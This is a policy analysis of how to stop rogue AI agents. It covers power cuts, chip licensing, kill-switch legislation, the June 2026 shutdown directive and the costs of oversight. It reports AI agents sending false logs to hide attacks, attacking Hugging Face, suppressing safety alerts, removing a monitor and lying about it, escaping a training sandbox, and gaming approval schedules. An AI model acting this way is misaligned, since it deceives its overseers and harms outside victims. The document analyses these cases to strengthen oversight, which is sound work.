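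A stop at the model service can affect many users beyond its target. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not verify nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). A company that wants to stop only some customers or agents has to build a way to tell them apart beforehand.

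### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last on their ladder of measures because it is the least precise and most costly. Their argument for it concerns a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation, where officials might quickly set the law aside.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space for their computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The developer can't stop the agent because it has no operational control over the adapted model. The agent has created so many credentials that nobody has a full list to cancel, and it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks.

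Even then, cutting the grid supply might not stop the agent. Data centres have generators and batteries to survive power cuts, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept them running after they lost the grid. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* (Gottlieb) describes a substation fire in Virginia in 2025 that left data centres on backup power for several days. US energy policy now relies on this ability. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed a distributor to move large customers onto backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). For a power cut to work, someone would also have to turn off the generators,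 which requires either the operator's cooperation or people inside the building.

The law is also slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap News, 2026) notes that the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a judge ruled. The white paper concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. Power cuts therefore have a fairly small role, which is to stop a dangerous agent that can't easily move when the building's operator won't help.

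### Chips that need a licence

Fail-safe defaults could in principle extend to hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS proposed this chiefly to enforce export controls and perhaps future treaties, so stopping a runaway agent would be a secondary use.

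Many of the parts already exist. Phones use similar modules to reject unauthorised software, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres. The hard part is protecting a chip from a well-funded owner who has physical access to it. CNAS proposed starting with software updates for exported chips, then adding hardware that shows signs of tampering, and finally hardware that prevents it. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. The scheme would also need records of who owns each chip, and some inspections.

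How fast such a licence could stop an agent depends on the licence's duration. If licences run for 30 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, half the chips will stop within 15 days of the regulator ending renewals, and the last will stop after 30. The agents that attacked Hugging Face finished their attack within three days. Daily licences would be quicker, but if the licensing service failed for more than a day, every chip under the scheme would stop. Licences would therefore be a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency. Their advantage is that nobody has to find the machine. If the regulator renews licences only for owners who can account for their chips, missing chips will eventually stop. Chips without the module would keep running, and so would properly licensed ones that an agent had rented under a false name.

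In December 2026 chip licensing was still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as something governments and developers might adopt if the risks warranted it. Congress was considering a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require the location of advanced chips to be verifiable through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. Knowing a chip's location would help an overseer find an agent, but it would not stop the chip. The chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. The act was one of three chip bills that might be added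 to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says this was the last approval that three export bills needed to be attached, but they were not yet law.

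A chip licence is also a switch that someone could misuse on a very large scale. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable depending on their design. It gave the security module in Apple's phones as a good example because the module protects the customer's own security and privacy.

### Copies that nobody can find

All of these levels depend on knowing something about where the agent is or what it uses. An open-weight model running on unidentified hardware can evade all of them. The developer isn't serving the model, so it has nothing to switch off. Carriers need an address to block, and an order to a data centre or utility has to specify a building. A stolen copy of a closed model poses the same problem.

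Such hardware may be hard to spot. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller and more numerous than those that could train it. Some are also outside the jurisdiction of whoever wants to stop the model. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so an ability that a developer can withdraw today may be impossible for anyone to withdraw a year from now.

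Organisations that deal with the agent can still refuse it access, but this protects only those that recognise it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AI systems that gain power before people notice, and says that shutting down servers or data centres faster would perhaps be "a minor palliative". Its main advice is to anticipate the danger and build cautiously. For open weights, that means the decisive safety check comes before publication, while the developer can still withhold them.

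## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it quickly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two strongest models offline within hours of receiving an order from the US Commerce Department. People still dispute whether the department had the right to order the shutdown and whether its evidence was good enough. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

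Three separate powers are involved: requiring that a shutdown mechanism exist, deciding that the grounds for using it are met, and carrying out the stop. With lifts, a legislature requires brakes, an inspector decides that a particular lift is unsafe, and the building's manager takes it out of service. For AI agents, a sensible division might look like this:

| Party | Requiring a mechanism | Deciding that the grounds are met | Carrying out the stop |
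|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In its contracts with deployers | For its own models, at any time | For the models it serves |
| Deployer | In its contracts with suppliers | For its own agents, at any time | Through the harness and credentials |
| Infrastructure owner | In its terms of service | When an agent attacks its own systems | On its network and machines |
| Regulator | By rules made under a statute | In an emergency, for a limited time | Only by ordering others to act |
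| Court | No role | When a stop lasts or someone contests it | By compelling an owner who refuses |

A company should be free to stop its own agents on suspicion alone, since it bears much of the loss from a false alarm. It is a worse judge of whether to leave them running, because the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A regulator loses no sales when a model stops, and it can compare reports from several companies, but it may have political motives or too few experts. Courts are more independent but usually too slow to issue the first shutdown order.

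A data centre operator can cut off an agent that the developer can't reach, but it rarely knows what customers' programs are doing, so it will usually need an order from somebody who does. Colgan and colleagues criticize current US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

### The June 2026 directive

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, an executive order set up voluntary pre-release testing of the most advanced models and expressly ruled out a licensing system. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" Anthropic's new models, or bypass their safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access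 to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

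The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details. It said the company had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rasser points out that no independent body validated the jailbreak claim before the government acted on it.

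The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export law covers technology as well as goods, and counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein finds this framework plausible on its face, but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Later in June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

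The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. His wording does not make clear whether the models had become safer or the department had changed its mind. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

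Export law was a poor fit for the problem. Even if Anthropic had been able to restrict access by nationality, American criminals could still have used models that were possibly dangerous in anyone's hands. Rozenshtein adds that controls on foreign employees could shut out researchers needed to fix the fault. Rasser would match the remedy to the finding, with a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak and an emergency order only for an acute threat.

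Improvising let the government move fast, which mattered if Sacks was right about the danger. An official may sometimes have to order a stop before the evidence is complete. But nothing in June required the department to produce that evidence by a set date, and the models stayed offline for 18 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the directive, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a power designed specifically for ordering shutdowns.

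The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Services for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the bill's scope could change considerably without another vote in Congress.

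These conditions would cover the largest developers, and perhaps cloud companies that earn enough from hosting other developers' models, but not many of the businesses that run agents. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the mid-sized hacking firm would probably earn too little to qualify. The developer would qualify but could not stop the firm's adapted copy. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is.

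A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require drills, so a switch could stay broken for years without anyone noticing. A technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it would not count as a violation. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due three months after the binding rules.

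The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would qualify, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
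- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance itself, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report the order to Congress. In July, OpenAI wrongly believed it had stopped every version of its model, and it had no such outside check.

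A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no date on which an order expires.

There is a good case for making the company obey first. Suppose that a wrongful stop costs users $50 million a day, and that a system which really is out of control does $1 billion of damage a day. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is the better choice when

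p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 50,

which means whenever p is above about 5%. This justifies a stop while the facts are unclear, but not one that drags on for months with no new evidence. Rasser would have restrictions lapse if the government missed its deadline for a written finding, whereas under the bill the government's silence keeps the order in force. It would be better to combine immediate obedience with an expiry date, perhaps after two weeks, unless someone independent of the Secretary had confirmed the grounds.

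Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if they concerned an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either penalty could ruin it. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, $20 million would be about 15% of a day's revenue, so paying the penalty might be cheaper than stopping. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

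In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued in August that continuing break-ins by AI agents made the bill urgent. The bill was still a proposal on 12 November, when Feldgoise and colleagues published their analysis. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a switch of this kind, but those voters may not support letting a particular official order its use.

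### Whether the power is preventive

The Secretary can give an order only once an incident "has occurred", but an incident need not involve any harm. If an agent interferes with a shutdown or hides its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could intervene before it damages anything. The power is therefore preventive on three of the four grounds. On the fourth, which depends on deaths or economic damage, the Secretary has to wait for serious harm.

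The power doesn't cover a danger that hasn't yet appeared in the system's own behaviour. If testers published a simple way to remove all of a model's safeguards, criminals could use it the same day, but no covered incident would have occurred. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only in its list of the graduated measures that CISA might require companies to be able to take. It doesn't authorise the Secretary to order those measures because of a risk.

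The June directive was such a case. The Commerce Department feared that people would misuse Anthropic's models. It did not allege that the models had resisted an instruction, hidden anything or pursued goals of their own. On the public facts, none of the four grounds would have applied. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nevertheless claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June directive and the Hugging Face break-in. If the bill had been law in June, the government would still have had to persuade Anthropic or read another statute too broadly.

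The grounds based on a system's behaviour are very broad. Concealing an action from a monitor is one of them, however minor the concealment. The OpenAI agent that suppressed its own safety alerts in October, during routine engineering, might well qualify, and so might the one that removed its monitor and then denied doing so. The Secretary could then order OpenAI to act against a model with a great many users, and the main limit would be that the order must be proportionate. A milder response, such as a demand for records, would suit such cases better.

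### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model carried out the attack while OpenAI was testing their cyber capabilities. The bill might not have applied, both because the attack happened during testing and because one of the models had not been released.

The CyberScoop article argues that by exempting "red-teaming or other structured testing", the bill leaves out the events that prompted it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which agents attacking a real company have left. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on an evaluation, and that the bill neither defines "other structured testing" nor requires it to be controlled. Both readings are reasonable. This ambiguity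 is a serious defect in an emergency law, because the company and the government could spend the first hours arguing over whether the law applied.

The pre-release model poses a different problem because the bill's conditions concern technology that a company offers to third parties. If each system must meet those conditions separately, the bill does not apply to a model that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI instead qualifies through the products it sells, the bill applies to all of its covered systems, released or not. A court might well prefer the second reading, because the first would also exempt every newly released model until it had earned $500 million in a previous calendar year.

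Even if the attack counted, an order would have come too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents were involved in the breach, so it could have reported as late as 4 August. The attack had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the last model involved on 29 July. The bill would fit the case much better if it exempted only conduct that stays inside the test environment and required notice within hours of an agent reaching an outsider's systems.

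### Other proposals in America and Europe

Two years earlier, California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have, before training began, a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy under their control. The developer would have controlled the switch, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court, though TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the bill as the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents but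 not to build an off switch.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom returned to the idea and issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They will advise on recommendations, so the order doesn't itself oblige any company to build a switch. One proposal under consideration would place independent reviewers inside AI companies to check their safety claims. This might help a regulator more than the switch would, because in June the government had to decide which of two companies to believe.

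Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a bill by Representative Tom Kean among the recent proposals to require kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals would authorise officials to order a shutdown. Without that authority, the company decides when to stop, which is adequate for a fault it wants to fix but not for a dispute like the one in June. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a much broader bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The government would then have decided against the most powerful systems before anyone had built them.

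The British government declined to follow. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that it rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, after supporters sought one through an amendment to legislation. The quotation in Hale's title continues "created in the US", and that limits what a British kill switch could do. A British minister could give orders to data centres in Britain but would have great difficulty stopping a model on an American company's servers. The minister might still want a clear power over an agent running in a British data centre.

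The European Union regulates shutdown mechanisms mainly according to how people use the system. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and halt them safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. The person at the button works for the deployer, the organisation using the system, so under Article 14 the deployer both decides on a shutdown and carries it out. Other provisions let authorities order a dangerous system off the market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions, so the Hugging Face attack would raise much the same question in Europe as in the United States.

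The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The case against government switches

The CyberScoop article's objection that attackers could exploit a compulsory switch is weak for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The bill lets the government order the company to act but doesn't give the government its own switch, and Anthropic was already able to switch off its models in June without any law requiring it. The objection is stronger for copies that run on a customer's machines, where a remote switch would give attackers a new way in. A law could avoid this by requiring the customer, not the developer, to control the switch for those copies.

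A mistaken order could do a lot of damage even if nobody attacks the switch. Legion told the court that losing access to Anthropic's models was eroding its viability as a business, and a bank or hospital could be in a worse position. The bill requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the Secretary has no explicit duty to do so when issuing an order, because proportionality refers to the incident and not to the effects of a shutdown. A simple amendment could require that assessment. Customers can also protect themselves by covering shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers, as TechTarget advises, and by arranging a backup from a different supplier.

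Political abuse is the most worrying objection because the June episode made it easy to imagine. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. When the directive came, the Secretary of Defense celebrated it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. A company in Anthropic's position would have reason to fear retaliation, though none of this proves it. The threat alone could win concessions from a company that depends on one or two models, especially if it is about to go public, as Anthropic was.

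Rasser replies that the government can still find a power to use if no lawful one is created, as it did in June. An agency with fixed-term leaders, written findings and court review would be harder to misuse than a system that depends on which chief executive can call which cabinet secretary. Anthropic accepts much of this. While complying with the directive under protest, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts.

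This is a strong argument for having a procedure, but the procedure has to be good, because an official who would hesitate to stretch export law might not hesitate to use a statute written for shutdowns. Under the bill, the same Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, issues the order and rules on the company's request to reconsider. The Secretary must consult the other two officials, but they have no veto. The bill would also exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the grounds for an order were real. An independent technical reviewer with access to the evidence would reduce the danger of misuse more than a higher threshold for issuing orders would.

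Foreign customers have a further reason to object. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), published in the Indian press two days after the June directive, argued that countries needed their own AI because a model that businesses around the world relied on had disappeared overnight. According to the CyberScoop article, a statutory switch is likely to deepen such fears, and Rasser warns that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards cheaper Chinese models. He thinks a transparent process that courts can review would restore some confidence. It probably would, but under the bill's procedure only the company that receives an order can appeal. Its customers, whether foreign or American, would have to find another way to challenge the order in court.

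An American order also can't stop a Chinese open-weight model running abroad, which limits what a national switch can achieve. But foreign models aren't the only danger. An American company controlled the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and an American official could have ordered it to stop them.

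## What oversight costs in deployment speed

An overseer who delays an agent also delays its useful work. This delay causes four kinds of loss, each affecting different people.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it | Who gains from the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later release | A developer keeps a finished model back for more tests | The developer, and customers who would have used the model | Mostly outsiders, and the developer if it would have been liable |
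| Slower operation | An agent waits for a person to approve a payment | The deployer and its customers | The deployer, and anyone a wrong action would have hurt |
| Lost capability | A model refuses to write working attack code | Legitimate users, such as a company testing its own defences | Potential victims of an attack |
| Disruption from a stop | Employees go unpaid because a clerk halted the payroll run | Everyone who relied on the agent | Whoever the agent would have harmed next |

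The people who lose from delayed deployment often aren't the ones who benefit from oversight. The losses are also easier to see than the benefits, because accounts show a lost week of sales but not a break-in that oversight prevented.

### When a delay is worth it

Let B be the weekly benefit of deploying a model, d the delay in weeks, L the loss from a disaster and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of one. The delay costs dB, assuming that a newer model replaces this one on the same date either way. It is worth it when

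Δp × L > dB.

If B, the weekly benefit of deployment, is $100 million, a two-week delay costs $200 million. If the extra work cuts the probability of disaster from 2% to 1%, the delay is worthwhile only if a disaster would cause a loss of more than $200 million ÷ 0.01 = $20 billion. This threshold is very sensitive to Δp, the reduction in probability, which nobody can measure well. If the work only cut the probability to 1.9%, the threshold would be $200 billion.

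This calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, but a developer may consider only its own. Suppose it receives 40% of the weekly benefit and would pay for only 10% of the damage from a disaster, because outsiders would bear the rest and could not recover the money. Waiting then costs it $80 million, so it gains from waiting only if the total loss would exceed $80 billion. For any loss between $20 billion and $80 billion, releasing the model at once benefits the company but harms society as a whole. Greater liability would narrow that range.

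A rival that deploys during the delay weakens the case for delaying mainly if its model is riskier. Suppose 40% of the customers switch to the rival during the delay and stay there, and that risk is proportional to use. If the rival's model carries a 2% risk, the delay lowers the total risk from 2% to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%. It costs society only $120 million, because the customers who switched don't have to wait. The loss from a disaster must still exceed $20 billion to justify the delay, even though the developer loses those customers. If the rival's model carries a 3% risk, the total falls only to 1.8%, and the loss must exceed $60 billion. If the rival's risk is above 3.5%, the delay makes a disaster more likely, so no loss is large enough to justify it.

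Waiting can also be useful when it repairs nothing, because it gives testers time to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and a flawed model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so the risk of disaster is again 2%. Two weeks of testing would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and the developer would then need ten more weeks to fix it. The tests cost $200 million, and the 8% chance of a $1 billion repair adds $80 million, for an expected cost of $280 million. Testing and repair lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points, so testing is worth it if a disaster would cause more than $17.5 billion in losses.

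If the model passes the first round, a second, equally sensitive round is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $62.5 billion, because a flaw is now much less likely. At some point the developer should stop testing and release the model. If the developer would release the model whatever the tests found, even the first round has no value.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI's slowdown, which stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time, is the best-documented case of a company accepting such delays. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that its unreleased Astra model, which had no part in the attack, might have a critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*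 (2026) reported the same day that the company had told the White House it would delay the release.

A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

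| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet from research clusters | July, after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, with a limited route for running code restored fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Before 18 August | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | Still on hold on 18 August |
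| Many Astra training and evaluation jobs | August | As each met stricter security rules, with safety and alignment work first |
| The run that reached the chatbot | 20 September | Never, as OpenAI planned a fresh run instead |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 25 September | Training on 1 October, without internet access |

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the October date but does not mention the largest run, so it is unclear whether that run has begun.

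How much money and time oversight takes is mostly unknown. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a figure. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini. The 20% overhead for monitoring is additional. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in August that OpenAI executives had no estimate of how long the new procedures would delay the company's models.

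Two weeks without some reinforcement learning cost OpenAI less than its total spending over that time, because work on products continued and the company moved researchers and computing power to alignment and monitoring. Investors' figures relayed by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, show that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the quarter to June and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion. It therefore spent almost $1.5 billion a week, and at that rate two weeks of total spending would be almost $3 billion. In September too, OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, running throughout.

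The length of the delay to Astra is also uncertain. The model came out on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), 27 days after OpenAI said it would hold the release back. The company had announced no earlier date, so the actual delay could be shorter or longer. Altman expected the reinforcement learning pause to affect later releases more than the next one, but nobody outside the company can see the schedule those releases would otherwise have followed. Some commenters quoted by Yicai suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

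The evidence of what OpenAI gained is better, especially for September. Before restarting training, it had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. They found security holes in nearly all the services that still linked those environments to the outside, such as logging and authentication, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, and its makers released a fix. The six-day training delay therefore also made many people outside OpenAI safer.

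The August work did not prevent the September escape, and the new procedures partly failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so OpenAI lost most of the benefit of fast detection.

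### Human approval as a bottleneck

Once a model is in use, the most common delay is waiting for human approval. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a software change and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If an agent writes the change ten times faster, the total time falls from 10 hours to 2.8, a speedup of only about 3.6 times. Even if the agent wrote the change instantly, the two-hour review would limit the speedup to five times.

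Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Review plausibly contributes to the gap, but releases also wait for testing, design decisions and demand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is only somewhat reassuring, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so the share could also stay flat if reviewers were missing more faults.

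Reviewers are likely to miss more risky requests as the volume grows, because of approval fatigue. In Waghmare and Sufi's replays of recorded agent runs, the approval rules triggered about 1,900 approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. At 30 seconds each, those requests would take about 16 hours to review, and all of them should be approved. People who do this for long will tend to approve without reading. A strategic agent could exploit the habit by putting its one risky request near the end of a long batch.

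Reviewing fewer requests can therefore be both faster and safer. Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 seconds a day. If she spends 10 seconds on each of 1,000 requests, she might catch 30% of the dangerous ones. If an automatic filter sends her only 100 requests, including 90% of the dangerous ones, she has 100 seconds for each. If she catches 90% of the dangerous requests she sees, she stops 81% of the total, and the other 900 requests don't wait for review. The catch rates are invented, but the comparison shows why Casper and Mindermann's concern about approval fatigue is a reason to choose approvals carefully rather than drop them.

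### Loosening oversight in stages

A deployer can also begin with strict approval and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah began such a pilot in October 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

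An error-free start justifies a modest amount of trust. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. Checking only a sample after that finds problems slowly. If the system makes one error in 200 prescriptions and a physician checks a tenth of all prescriptions, about 2,000 patients on average will receive one before the physician sees an error. That schedule is acceptable for acne, partly because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

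Stages work less well on a strategic agent. An agent that knows approval ends after 100 cases has a reason to behave well until then. There is no evidence that Nolla's system does this, but a designer who copied the schedule for an agent with a payment key would have to consider it. Random samples help because the agent can't tell which cases somebody will check. A hard limit on the agent's actions helps more because it applies as strictly to the 5,000th case as to the first.

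Developers release models in stages too. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company offered Astra first to businesses in its Trusted Access Program and later to other paying customers. This makes delay less harmful, because some customers benefit immediately while the developer learns from their use. But the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, so the stages have to begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

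### Whether brakes help or hurt in a race

Some people argue that reliable shutdown mechanisms may speed up the adoption of agents, much as better brakes let railways run faster trains. Suppose an agent would save the online shop $2,000 a month but has a 1% chance each month of a serious fault. If nobody could stop it in time, the fault would cost $500,000. That is an expected loss of $5,000 a month, so the shop would be wise not to use the agent. If a shutdown mechanism limited the damage to $10,000, the expected loss would fall to $100 a month. Even if the mechanism cost $300 a month to maintain, the shop would come out $1,600 a month ahead and would have a reason to adopt the agent.

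This works because the shop would bear the loss. If most of the loss fell on strangers, the shop might adopt the agent without a shutdown mechanism, since the mechanism would only be an expense. Market demand will therefore produce good shutdown mechanisms for billing errors more readily than for attacks on other companies, where somebody has to require them.

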